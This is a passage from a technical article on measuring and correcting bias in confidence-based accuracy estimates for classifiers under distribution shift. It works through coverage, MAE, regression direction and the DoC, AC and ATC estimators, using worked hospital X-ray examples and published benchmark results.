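For the five hospitals, that is 0.0100 + 0.0050 + 0.0002 = 0.0152, the same as the average of the five squared errors. About two thirds of the squared error comes from the offset and a third from the slope. Subtracting 0.10 from every estimate would remove the offset, but the estimate would still be 11 points too high at hospital 1 and 11 points too low at hospital 5. Correcting the slope as well would leave errors of only a few points.

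McPhee and Walmsley (2017), in *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models*, recommend a version of this split that they trace to the economist Theil. They fit the line in the other direction, predicting the true accuracy from the estimate. The offset's share stays the same, but at the five hospitals the slope's share falls from 33% to 29% and the scatter's rises from 1% to 5%. The choice of line matters much more when the scatter is large.

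### Four summary numbers

With dozens of shifts, researchers usually report averages instead of the whole plot. Four are useful here:

- **Mean signed error:** the average of estimate minus truth, which is the offset. Positive means too optimistic.
- **Mean absolute error (MAE):** the average size of the error, ignoring its sign.
- **Coverage:** the share of shifts on which the estimate doesn't exceed the true accuracy.
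- **Average overestimation:** the average error on only those shifts where the estimate is too high.

MAE is the most common of these, and it can't reveal bias. A second estimator whose errors at the five hospitals were the same size but opposite in sign would give estimates of 0.29, 0.47, 0.60, 0.73 and 0.91, and it would have the same MAE.

| | Original estimator | Reversed estimator |
|---|---|---|
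| Mean signed error | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| MAE | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Coverage | 20% | 80% |
| Average overestimation | 0.1275 | 0.01 |

Suppose each hospital will use the classifier only if it is at least 70% accurate. With the original estimator, hospitals 1 and 2 would adopt it, although its accuracy there is 50% and 60%. With the reversed estimator, hospital 3 would turn down a classifier that just meets the standard. The first mistake puts patients at risk, while the second wastes a usable tool, yet the two estimators have the same MAE.

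In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) report coverage and average overestimation alongside MAE because they were looking for a guaranteed limit on a classifier's error. Coverage is easy to misread. A coverage of 50% is no sign of bias, since an estimator that overestimates and underestimates equally often has a coverage of about 50%. An estimator that always answers "0% accurate" has a coverage of 100%. Coverage also ignores the size of the errors, so an overestimate of 0.1 points lowers it as much as one of 40 points.

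The mean signed error can be worked out from the other three numbers. MAE adds the overestimates to the underestimates, and the mean signed error subtracts the underestimates instead. The overestimates contribute (1 − coverage) × average overestimation to both, so

mean signed error = 2 × (1 − coverage) × average overestimation − MAE.

For the original estimator, this gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.1275 − 0.104 = 0.10, as it should. The formula is useful because many papers don't report the signed error.

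### Check the axes first

A point above the line is an overestimate of accuracy only in some plots. If true accuracy is on the vertical axis, points above the line are underestimates. Other plots show the accuracy gap, and if the gap estimate is too small, the accuracy estimate is too high.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Points above y = x |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Too optimistic |
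| True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Too pessimistic |
| Actual gap | Predicted gap | Too optimistic |
| Predicted gap | Actual gap | Too pessimistic |

In the supplement to their paper, Guillory and colleagues plot the actual gap against the predicted gap for twelve networks on natural shifts. Nearly all the points for confidence-based estimators lie above the line, meaning the classifier lost more accuracy than predicted, so they rightly call these estimates optimistic. Optimistic estimates also lie above the line in a plot of estimated against true accuracy, because the gap plot both swaps the axes and replaces accuracy with its loss, and the two reversals cancel.

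### The bias on eleven image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison is useful for detecting bias because it covers many kinds of shift. They used 11 image datasets, including four BREEDS tasks with new subtypes, tumour slides from other hospitals, satellite photographs from later years, corrupted CIFAR images, and several collections where the source and target differ in visual style. The classifiers were ResNets and DenseNets, some trained in the ordinary way and some also trained on unlabelled target images.

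They compared AC with three other estimators. Difference of confidences (DoC) uses the drop in AC from source to target as its estimate of the drop in accuracy, and here it was not fitted to labelled shifts. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the model's outputs with the source labels. All four used temperatures fitted on source data.

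The table gives their results for classifiers trained without domain-adversarial training, a technique that penalises a network if its internal features reveal whether an image comes from the source or the target. The values in the last column are calculated from their figures using the formula above.

| Estimator | Coverage | Average overestimation (points) | MAE (points) | Mean signed error (points) |
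|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10% | 11.9 | 10.9 | +10.6 |
| DoC | 17% | 12.4 | 10.6 | +10.1 |
| ATC | 29% | 8.2 | 6.7 | +5.1 |
| COT | 26% | 8.6 | 7.0 | +5.8 |

AC was too high nine times out of ten. Its mean signed error was almost as large as its MAE, so nearly all of its error was overestimation. On the few shifts where it was too low, it was off by less than two points on average. ATC and COT were more accurate but still too high on about three quarters of the shifts. With domain-adversarial training, the coverage of all four estimators was even lower, between 2% and 17%.

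These numbers are too lopsided to be chance. The reported standard errors imply about 90 predictions for each estimator. If over- and underestimates were equally likely and the predictions were independent, about 45 would be covered, give or take five, but AC covered 9 and ATC covered 26. The predictions aren't independent, since the same datasets recur with different training methods, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A more serious limit is that all the networks use designs from 2015 and 2016, so the size of the bias may be different for current models.

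Raising coverage to a high level makes the estimates less accurate. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried subtracting a constant from AC, chosen on all the datasets but one to reach 90% coverage. On the dataset left out, coverage averaged 88%, but MAE rose from 10.6 to 15.3 points, because a constant large enough to keep 90% of the estimates from being too high makes most of them much too low. (The 10.6 comes from a separate appendix table, where AC's starting figures differ slightly.)

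### Does overestimation grow as accuracy falls?

Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimates get larger as the true accuracy falls, and concluded that the estimates are least reliable when reliability matters most. In their plot, the points for AC, ATC and COT are near the identity line at high accuracies and further above it at low ones.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Write e for the estimate and t for the truth, and suppose that e = a + b·t plus scatter unrelated to t. Then

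e − t = a − (1 − b)·t + scatter.

The error falls as t rises whenever b is less than 1, meaning that the estimator responds too weakly to changes in accuracy. In the extreme case, it doesn't respond at all. If a hospital ignored its X-rays and always guessed 80%, the guess would be 10 points too high when true accuracy was 70% and 30 points too high when it was 50%. The overestimate would grow by one point for every point of accuracy lost, even though the guess contains no information about the shift.

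A slope below 1 can even belong to an estimator that misleads nobody. Suppose it is tried on four shifts:

| True accuracy | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The errors average +0.10 when true accuracy is 0.50, zero when it is 0.70 and −0.10 when it is 0.90. So b is 0.5, as at the five hospitals, and a plot of error against true accuracy slopes down just as steeply. But true accuracy averages 0.60 when the estimate is 0.60, and 0.80 when the estimate is 0.80. The estimator is imprecise, but no correction based on the estimate alone would improve it.

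Noise in the measured accuracy can also produce the slope. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, describe this problem in medicine, where researchers often plot the difference between a new instrument and a standard one against the standard. When the standard reads too high for a patient, the difference is too low, so the plot slopes downwards even if neither instrument is biased. For two instruments with equal variance and correlation ρ, the correlation between the difference and the standard is −√((1 − ρ)/2). In their example, 200 people had their blood pressure measured at the arm and at the finger. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading, so the choice of axis reversed the conclusion.

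Bland and Altman advise plotting the difference against the average of the two readings. Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argues for plotting against X alone when X is a reference method. An accuracy measured on thousands of labelled images is close to a reference, so noise in it usually adds little slope. The effect isn't always negligible, because some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets had as few as 68 images, and an accuracy near 50% measured on that many has a standard error of six points. If true accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, noise of that size would change the slope of a perfect estimator from 1 to about 0.92. In the four-shift example, the errors would slope downwards even if plotted against the average, because the estimates vary less than the true accuracies do.

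The upward bias is still well supported. In the four-shift example, overestimates at low accuracy are balanced by underestimates at high accuracy, but in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, AC was too high by more than ten points on average and seldom too low. The bias may grow at low accuracies because the estimator reacts too weakly, or only because it is imprecise. A plot of error against true accuracy can't distinguish the two.

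### Two regressions for two questions

We can separate them by regressing true accuracy on the estimate, instead of the reverse. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs this regression because it knows the estimate and wants the true accuracy. The slope, c, is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the estimates. For the four shifts c is 1, and for the five hospitals it is 0.01/0.0052, or about 1.9. At those hospitals, an estimate ten points lower comes with an accuracy about 19 points lower, so anyone who took the estimates at face value would be badly misled about the hard cases.

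The product of the two slopes, b × c, equals R², the squared correlation between estimate and truth. R² is 0.96 for the five hospitals and 0.5 for the four shifts. If an estimator is right on average at every value it gives, c is 1 and b equals R², so b is below 1 unless the estimator is perfect.

People who build environmental models have long disagreed about whether to regress observations on predictions or predictions on observations. Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues (2008), in *How to evaluate models*, favour the first, and point out that R² is the same either way but the slope and intercept are not, so the verdict on a model can depend on the choice. Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019), in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*, argue for the second, using a deliberately poor simulation of a Belgian river that underestimated floods and overestimated low flows. Regressing the simulated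 flows on the observed ones showed these errors clearly, whereas the reverse regression gave a line close to the identity line and made the simulation look fine.

Both sides have a point, since they want to know different things. Pauwels and colleagues want to describe how the model behaves in a flood, so they have to start from the observed flow, while someone who has only tonight's forecast has to start from the forecast. Economists test forecasts the second way. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) regresses actual on predicted values for quarterly forecasts made since 1968, and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. The inflation forecasts did badly on this test and tended to be too low.

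The regression of truth on estimate also gives a correction. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, recommends it for that reason, because it supplies what one needs to recalibrate an instrument. For the five hospitals the line is

expected accuracy = 0.70 + 1.92 × (estimate − 0.80),

so a sixth hospital with an estimate of 0.75 should expect an accuracy of about 0.60. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, add that one should give a 95% prediction interval, the range that is likely to contain the single new value. With only five hospitals to learn from, the interval here runs from 0.47 to 0.73, even though the points lie close to the line.

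This line depends on which shifts were used to fit it, which is a weakness for any correction learned from benchmarks. Take an estimator with b = 0.5 and scatter with a standard deviation of five points. On a benchmark where true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, c is 1.6, so the estimates need stretching. On a benchmark where they have a standard deviation of five points, c is 0.4, so the estimates need shrinking towards the mean. The estimator is the same in both cases, but when accuracies hardly vary, most of the variation in the estimates is noise and should mostly be ignored. A hospital that uses a line fitted on a benchmark is assuming that its own shift could have come from the same collection of shifts.

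Rosenfeld and Garg don't report this regression. The best evidence that AC reacts too weakly is still Su and colleagues' work on new subtypes, where accuracy fell much further than confidence. This suggests that c is well above 1 on shifts of that type.

### What correlation leaves out

Many papers judge accuracy estimators by correlation. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compare ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models, and their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For each dataset, they rank the n models by true accuracy and again by the method's score, take the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each model, and compute

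ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The formula uses only the ranks. If a method overestimated every model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 30 points, all the dᵢ would be zero and ρ would be 1. The original and reversed estimators for the five hospitals also both have a rank correlation of 1, although one is ten points too high on average and the other ten points too low.

Estimates can be close to the true accuracies even when their rank correlation with them is low. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and their estimates are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. The estimates reverse the models' order, so ρ is −1, but the mean signed error is zero and the MAE is only 1.3 points.

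Yu and colleagues have sensible reasons for using rank correlation (ρ) instead of estimation error. Most methods in this field produce a score that should rise with accuracy but doesn't estimate it, so there is no error to measure. And someone with a pool of models often only wants to pick the best one. Yu and colleagues also prefer ranks to R² because R² can be misleadingly high. In one of their examples, R² was 0.91 but ρ was only 0.48, because a few very inaccurate models made a loose cloud of points look like a line. In another, R² was 0.88 even though better models got lower scores (ρ was −0.91). These are good arguments for using ρ to choose between models, but a hospital with one classifier can't use ρ to judge whether an accuracy estimate of 78% is right.

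Ordinary correlation also fails to detect a constant bias, since adding a constant to every estimate leaves it unchanged. Bland and Altman's 2003 paper gives an example from bone scans, where two ways of measuring density had a correlation of 0.98. The points lay close to their line of best fit, but nearly all of them were on one side of the identity line. Correlation also depends on the spread of the cases. In the paper's simulated data, it was 0.86 overall but about 0.6 within each half of the range, although the measurement error was the same throughout. An estimator can therefore have a high correlation just because a benchmark mixes very mild shifts with very severe ones.

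McPhee and Walmsley show that R² can stay the same even when a model's error roughly doubles. They took data from 80 steers used to test a model that predicts the fat thickness of cattle, and made two altered copies. In one they added 3 mm to every observed value, and in the other they flipped the observed values around their mean, so that the steers predicted to be fattest tended to be the leanest. R² was 0.43 in all three cases, but the root mean squared error was 1.7 mm for the real data, 3.5 mm with the added offset and 3.7 mm with the values flipped. Splitting the squared error into offset, slope and scatter showed the main source of error in each case: scatter made up 94% of it in the real data, offset 76% in the shifted copy, and slope 79% in the flipped copy.

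## Subtracting the bias measured on source data

The new hospital can't measure the classifier's residual because its X-rays are unlabelled, but the developers can measure it on their own labelled X-rays. The simplest correction subtracts the developers' figure from the AC at the new hospital, assuming the classifier is equally overconfident in both places.

Guillory and colleagues reached the same estimate by a different route. They start from the difference of confidences,

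DoC = AC(source) − AC(target),

and take the fall in confidence as an estimate of the fall in accuracy:

estimated target accuracy = Acc(source) − DoC.

This is unfitted DoC, which they call DoC-Feat. In most of their paper, "DoC" alone means a regression that they fit on labelled shifts. Zang and colleagues and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) both include the unfitted version as a baseline and call it "DoC". Error figures for "DoC" in different papers can therefore come from different methods.

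Writing out DoC shows that the two routes agree:

Acc(source) − AC(source) + AC(target) = AC(target) − r(source).

The true target accuracy is AC(target) − r(target), so

estimate − truth = r(target) − r(source).

By the identity in the first section, the accuracy gap equals DoC plus the target residual minus the source residual. Unfitted DoC leaves out both residuals, so it is exact only if they are equal. They don't have to be zero. For example, the estimate would be exact for a classifier that is ten points overconfident on both source and target data.

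Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.76 and an AC of 0.80 on source data. On the target, its AC is 0.62 and its true accuracy, still unknown, is 0.40. The source residual is 0.04, so unfitted DoC estimates the target accuracy as 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58. The AC estimate is too high by 0.22 and the unfitted DoC estimate by 0.18. The DoC error remains because accuracy fell by 36 points while AC fell by only 18.

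Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, print the formula for the error rate with the two confidences swapped, so the estimated error falls when confidence falls. In the example, that version gives an error rate of 0.24 + 0.62 − 0.80 = 0.06, or 94% accuracy. It is almost certainly a misprint, because their results behave as the correct formula predicts. Zang and colleagues print the error form correctly, as the source error rate plus the increase in the average of 1 − confidence.

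### When the correction helps

AC is off by r(target), and unfitted DoC is off by r(target) − r(source). DoC is therefore closer to the truth when the source residual has the same sign as the target residual and is less than twice as large. Here is the same target, with an AC of 0.62 and a true accuracy of 0.40, for classifiers with different source residuals:

| Source residual | Unfitted DoC | Error |
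|---|---|---|
| +0.22 | 0.40 | 0 |
| +0.04 | 0.58 | +0.18 |
| 0 | 0.62 | +0.22 |
| −0.04 | 0.66 | +0.26 |

In the last row the classifier is underconfident on the source and overconfident on the target, so the correction raises an estimate that is already too high. This could happen with the chest X-ray networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, which were underconfident on Stanford images. If one of them were overconfident at another hospital, AC alone would be the better estimate.

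In a plot of estimated against true accuracy, the correction moves all of one classifier's points down by the same distance, r(source). This can reduce the offset but does not change the slope. Without any shift, the corrected estimate equals the source accuracy, so that point lies on the identity line. As true accuracy falls under shift, the corrected estimate falls only as fast as AC, which in the example is half as fast as true accuracy.

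Li and colleagues correct each input's confidence instead of the average because they also want to estimate measures such as sensitivity, which need a probability for each case. They replace every confidence q with q − d, where d is the source residual. The corrected values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they may need clipping. If d is −0.04, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 1.03 and is clipped to 1, so the average rises by less than 0.04.

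They also propose a version with a separate d for each predicted class. Suppose that at the developers' hospital the classifier reports pneumonia in 10% of images, with an AC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60 on those images. On the other 90%, both figures are 0.95. The overall source residual is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. If the classifier reports pneumonia in 40% of images at the new hospital and its overconfidence for each predicted class stays the same, the target residual is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. Ordinary DoC would still subtract 0.02, making its accuracy estimate six percentage points too high, while the class-specific version would be exact.

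The class-specific correction assumes that the residual within each predicted class stays the same, but label shift can change it. Take the classifier from the first section, which correctly identifies 60% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients are sick, 57% of its positive predictions are right, and when 40% are sick, 89% are right. Unless the average confidence of those predictions rises as much, the correction will subtract too much from them.

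### Temperature scaling leaves little to subtract

If temperature scaling removes the source residual, unfitted DoC and AC become the same estimate. With the variant that chooses the temperature at which AC matches the source accuracy, they are identical on the data used to choose it. The usual method minimises the negative log-likelihood instead. At the best temperature,

average of z_y = average of Σ_k p_k z_k,

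where z_y is the logit of the correct class and p_k are the scaled probabilities. This condition balances logits, not confidences, so a small source residual can remain.

Garg and colleagues report AC and unfitted DoC with and without temperature scaling, so we can use their results to test this prediction. They trained DenseNet-121 networks for most image tasks and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, for text. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of their tasks, averaged over four training runs with different random seeds. ENTITY-13 is one of the BREEDS tasks. FMoW contains satellite images from later years and various regions, RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, and Amazon contains product reviews by new reviewers.

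| Target data | AC, unscaled | DoC, unscaled | AC, scaled | DoC, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 13.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| ENTITY-13, familiar subtypes | 25.0 | 19.1 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| ENTITY-13, new subtypes | 38.3 | 32.4 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Amazon | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
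| FMoW | 33.5 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| RxRx1 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The prediction mostly holds. On natural ImageNet shifts, DoC cut the error by ten points before scaling and by about a quarter of a point after it. In 17 of the 20 reported combinations of dataset and shift, the errors of AC and DoC after scaling were within one point of each other. (ATC, which counts confidences above a threshold, had a lower error than both in all 20.) In Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, AC and DoC also had almost the same bias after scaling.

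Garg and colleagues fitted the temperature on the same source images they used to measure DoC's source accuracy, which favours this result. With separate images, sampling error would probably leave a slightly larger source residual. But a single parameter can't overfit much, so the effect should be small with thousands of images.

The subtraction is crude because it doesn't account for how hard the target is. If AC is too high on every target by more than the source residual, DoC lowers the MAE by exactly that residual. In the unscaled columns, the CIFAR-10 error fell from 9.88 to 7.25 points on a newly collected test set and from 16.50 to 13.87 on corrupted images, a reduction of 2.63 both times. For ENTITY-13, the error fell by 5.89 points on familiar subtypes and 5.90 on new ones, which was about a quarter of AC's error on the familiar subtypes and less than a sixth on the new ones. The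 matching reductions within each dataset suggest that AC was too high on nearly all of these targets, which the MAE alone can't show.

After scaling, DoC's correction on ENTITY-13 was only 0.4 points, while the error on new subtypes was more than 21 points. On the other three BREEDS tasks, the error on new subtypes was between 25 and 30 points with either estimate. Almost all of this bias appears only under the shift, so no measurement on source data could have revealed it.

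### Why scaling does more than subtracting

Temperature scaling and DoC both use the source labels to correct overconfidence, but scaling usually does it better. Scaled AC had a lower error than unscaled DoC in 19 of the 20 combinations. On new ENTITY-13 subtypes, for example, the error was 21.6 points for scaled AC and 32.4 for unscaled DoC.

The likely reason is that when a network is very overconfident, its confidence barely falls even if its logits move much closer together. Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 6 for every source input and by 4 for every target input. The confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.982, so DoC is only 1.6 points. With a temperature of 2, the differences become 3 and 2, the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.881, and DoC is 7.2 points. A higher temperature can recover a fall in confidence that the softmax has made very small, but subtracting a constant can't.

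Subtracting the source bias after scaling can be worthwhile, even though it usually adds little. On corrupted ImageNet images, scaling lowered DoC's error from 13.6 to 7.9 points, mostly because the scaled confidences respond more strongly to the shift.

### The three exceptions

FMoW is the most striking exception. After scaling, AC was off by 12.8 points and DoC by 4.5. But the standard deviation of AC's error over the four runs was 12.06 points, compared with 0.13 before scaling. The simplest explanation is that the scaling failed in one run.

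The numbers fit this closely. If one run kept the unscaled error of 33.53 points and the other three had errors of 5.94, the mean would be 12.84, as reported, and the standard deviation would be 11.95. A second network, ResNet-50, also supports this. Its scaled errors on FMoW were 5.0 points for AC and 3.5 for DoC, with no sign of a failed run. DoC's typical benefit on this dataset is therefore probably one or two points, not eight.

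The apparent failure barely affected DoC, because DoC subtracts whatever source residual is left in each run. This makes it a useful safeguard against bad calibration. It takes almost no compute, and comparing it with AC immediately shows whether the scaling has worked on the source.

On CIFAR-100, DoC still reduced the error from 13.1 to 10.1 points after scaling. Subtracting a source residual can't change the error on any dataset by more than the size of that residual, so scaling must have left a residual of at least three points. AC's error varied by less than a point between runs, so one failed run can't explain the reduction here.

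On RxRx1, DoC was worse than AC after scaling, with an error of 6.0 points compared with 4.8. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with 6.3 compared with 5.2. Scaling must have left a small source residual that usually had the opposite sign to the target residual, as in the last row of the invented table. The networks may have been slightly underconfident on the source and overconfident on new batches, or the reverse, but absolute errors don't show which.

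### Twelve ImageNet networks

Guillory and colleagues tested AC and unfitted DoC without scaling on twelve ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to wide ResNets. Several had been trained with methods meant to make them robust to corruption. They split the 19 corruption types into a first group of 11 and a second group of 8. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, and its first column shows the error from assuming that accuracy doesn't change.

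| Target data | Source accuracy | AC | Unfitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions, first group | 32.0 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Corruptions, second group | 32.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Natural shifts | 23.4 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 86.5 | 47.6 | 47.4 |

(For natural shifts, the main text of the paper gives AC's error as 9.2 points, and the 8.7 comes from the supplement.)

DoC removed about 40% of AC's error on corruptions, 17% on natural shifts and almost none on ImageNet-A. These improvements are much smaller than the ten points Garg and colleagues found on natural ImageNet shifts before scaling. Guillory and colleagues' networks were probably much less overconfident on the source data, which would leave DoC less to correct.

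ImageNet-A shows that a source residual can be a poor guide to the bias on a selected test set. The networks get nearly all of these photographs wrong, so AC is almost certainly too high for every network. If so, subtracting the source residual reduces the error by the average residual, which was only 0.2 points. The 47-point bias appeared only on the selected photographs. On ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, AC was about right on average, although some networks may have been overconfident and others underconfident.

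### Reviews of films and businesses

In 2025, Moreo compared 14 ways of predicting accuracy under covariate shift, and DoC had the best average rank. The task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three collections: film reviews by IMDb users, short reviews by Rotten Tomatoes critics, and Yelp reviews of businesses. He tested three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with each collection as the source and each of the other two as the target. For every combination he built 100 test sets of 250 reviews, starting with only source reviews and gradually replacing them with target reviews.

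His DoC is a regression, but he fitted it on 100 random samples of source data, without any shifted examples. Such a regression can only learn from chance variation between the samples. Its line passes roughly through the source accuracy and source AC, and its slope is approximately

covariance of confidence and correctness ÷ variance of confidence,

where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If the classifier is calibrated on the source, this ratio is 1 and the regression reproduces unfitted DoC, apart from sampling noise. If it isn't calibrated, the slope can be different. The experiment is therefore close to a test of unfitted DoC, but not identical to one.

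Moreo doesn't list AC among his methods, but one of them amounts to the same thing. It averages the probability of "positive" over the reviews that the model calls positive, does the same with "negative" for the rest, and combines the two averages in proportion to their numbers. With two classes, those are exactly the confidences. Averaging his results over the six pairs of source and target gives these errors in points:

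| Language model | Source accuracy | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| DistilBERT | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa | 5.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| All three | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

DoC's overall advantage over AC comes entirely from BERT. When BERT was trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on IMDb, its source and target accuracy differed by only 2.4 points on average, but AC's estimates were off by 9.1 points. AC's larger error would be expected if the model was already miscalibrated on the source data. DoC reduced the error to 2.4 points.

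The correction made the estimate worse for RoBERTa. On the shift from Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes, the error was 11.3 points when source accuracy was used as the estimate, 2.4 with AC and 5.7 with DoC. AC already reflected most of the change in accuracy, and the correction undid part of that. RoBERTa may have been underconfident on Yelp, or the regression may have had a slope below 1.

The differences in average rank between DoC (4.70), ATC (5.03) and the method equivalent to AC (5.15) were also not statistically significant. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same as on the source did at least as well as DoC in 5 of the 18 combinations of model, source and target, all with Rotten Tomatoes as the source. Accuracy changed little in those cases, so there was little for DoC to predict. DoC was more useful when Yelp was the source and the changes were larger, with an average error of 5.2 points against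 8.4 for source accuracy. But Moreo found that none of the methods could compensate for the strongest shifts, where most or all of the reviews came from the target.

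## Fitting the accuracy gap on labelled shifts

Even with the source residual subtracted, the estimate falls only as fast as average confidence (AC), which fell half as fast as accuracy in the previous section's invented example. The right correction there would have doubled the fall in confidence. The developers can't learn that factor of two from source data, where nothing has shifted, but they can estimate it from other shifts that have labels. They measure how much accuracy falls on those shifts for each point that confidence falls, and assume that the target behaves the same way.

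Guillory and colleagues built their main method on this idea. Labels for such shifts cost almost nothing, since a blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. For one classifier, the procedure is:

1. Corrupt labelled source images in various ways to make a set of labelled shifts.
2. On each shift, compute the difference of confidences (DoC) and the accuracy gap.
3. Fit a straight line, gap = α + β × DoC, by least squares.
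4. Compute DoC on the unlabelled target and read the predicted gap off the line.
5. Subtract the predicted gap from the source accuracy.

(In the paper, the formula for the last step adds the gap, although the paper defines it as source accuracy minus target accuracy. The plus sign is probably a slip.)

The classifier in the example has an accuracy of 0.76 and an AC of 0.80 on source data. Suppose its developers make three labelled shifts:

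| Labelled shift | AC | Accuracy | DoC | Accuracy gap | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Low contrast | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

DoC averages 0.10 and the gap averages 0.18. The products of their paired deviations from these averages sum to 0.009, and the squared deviations in DoC sum to 0.005. The slope β is 0.009 / 0.005 = 1.8, and the intercept α is 0.18 − 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.

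On the target, DoC is 0.18. The fitted line predicts an accuracy gap of 0.324, so the estimated accuracy is 0.436, much closer to the true 0.40 than the 0.58 from unfitted DoC. But fitting on other corruptions might have given a slope of 1.2 and an estimate of 0.544. The correct estimate requires a slope of 2, and we can't tell from the unlabelled target data which corruptions would give a slope closer to that.

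Fitting can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the fitted line passes through the origin with slope β, and the gap on the target is ρ times its DoC. The fitted estimate then has an error of |ρ − β| × DoC. Unfitted DoC is equivalent to a slope of 1, so its error is |ρ − 1| × DoC. If ρ = 2, any slope between 1 and 3 reduces the error, but if ρ = 1.2, a slope of 1.8 triples it.

### Gap, residual or accuracy?

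The regression could just as well predict the residual, or the accuracy itself. For a single classifier it makes no difference. Write A_s and C_s for its accuracy and AC on the source, and A_i and C_i for the same quantities on labelled shift i. The three regressions are:

- **gap on DoC:** A_s − A_i = α + β(C_s − C_i)
- **residual on AC:** C_i − A_i = u + v·C_i
- **accuracy on AC:** A_i = a + b·C_i

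Solving each for the accuracy of a target with average confidence C gives

- (A_s − α − β·C_s) + β·C
- −u + (1 − v)·C
- a + b·C

Each regression estimates accuracy as a straight line in C and, because its intercept is free, can produce any such line. On every labelled shift, each regression's error is, up to sign, the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. All three therefore minimise the same sum of squares over the same set of lines. As long as AC differs between at least two of the shifts, only one line minimises this sum, so all three give the same predictions and b = β = 1 − v.

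In the example, regressing accuracy on AC gives −0.68 + 1.8 × AC, which predicts an accuracy of 0.436 at the target's AC of 0.62. Regressing the residual on AC gives 0.68 − 0.8 × AC, which predicts a residual of 0.184. Subtracting that from 0.62 gives the same accuracy, 0.436.

No established method seems to be called residual correction. By this argument, a separate method is unnecessary for one classifier and a straight-line fit, because fitted DoC is already a regression on the residual.

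The source accuracy cancels out of the prediction. If the developers had wrongly measured it as 0.78, every gap would be 0.02 larger, the intercept would rise by 0.02, and subtracting the larger predicted gap from the larger source accuracy would again give 0.436. We also can't use R² to judge which quantity is easier to predict. In the example, the errors are the same for both, but R² is 0.96 for the gap and 0.84 for the residual because the gap varies more from shift to shift.

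The equivalence depends on the set-up, and it fails in several common situations.

Fitting the gap regression without an intercept makes the estimate on unshifted data equal the source accuracy, which is sensible. In the example, the estimate stays at 0.436 because the intercept was already zero. Regressing accuracy on AC without an intercept assumes that accuracy is a fixed fraction of confidence, and gives an estimate of 0.516.

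**Several classifiers in one regression.** Suppose a second classifier has the same source accuracy as the first but an AC of 0.95, and loses accuracy and confidence at the same rates. The two classifiers fall on the same line when the gap is plotted against DoC, but on parallel lines when accuracy is plotted against AC, so a single regression of accuracy on AC cannot fit both exactly.

**Regularisation.** Ridge regression penalises large slopes, which steadies a fit with few data points. Under a very strong penalty, the gap regression predicts the average gap for every target, so its estimate is 0.58 whatever the target's confidence. The residual regression predicts the average residual, 0.12, and subtracting this from the target's AC gives an estimate of 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. This is a reason to model the residual when labelled shifts are scarce, because the estimate then falls back on AC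 with a constant correction instead of ignoring the target.

When a target such as ImageNet-Rendition has fewer classes than the source, the source accuracy and source AC come from the shared classes alone. Suppose the classifier in the example faces a target with easier classes, on which its source accuracy is 0.90 and its source AC is 0.92. If AC on the target is 0.74, DoC is again 0.18, and the gap regression gives 0.90 − 0.324 = 0.576. The accuracy regression, which doesn't use the source values, gives 0.652.

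### From corruptions to natural shifts

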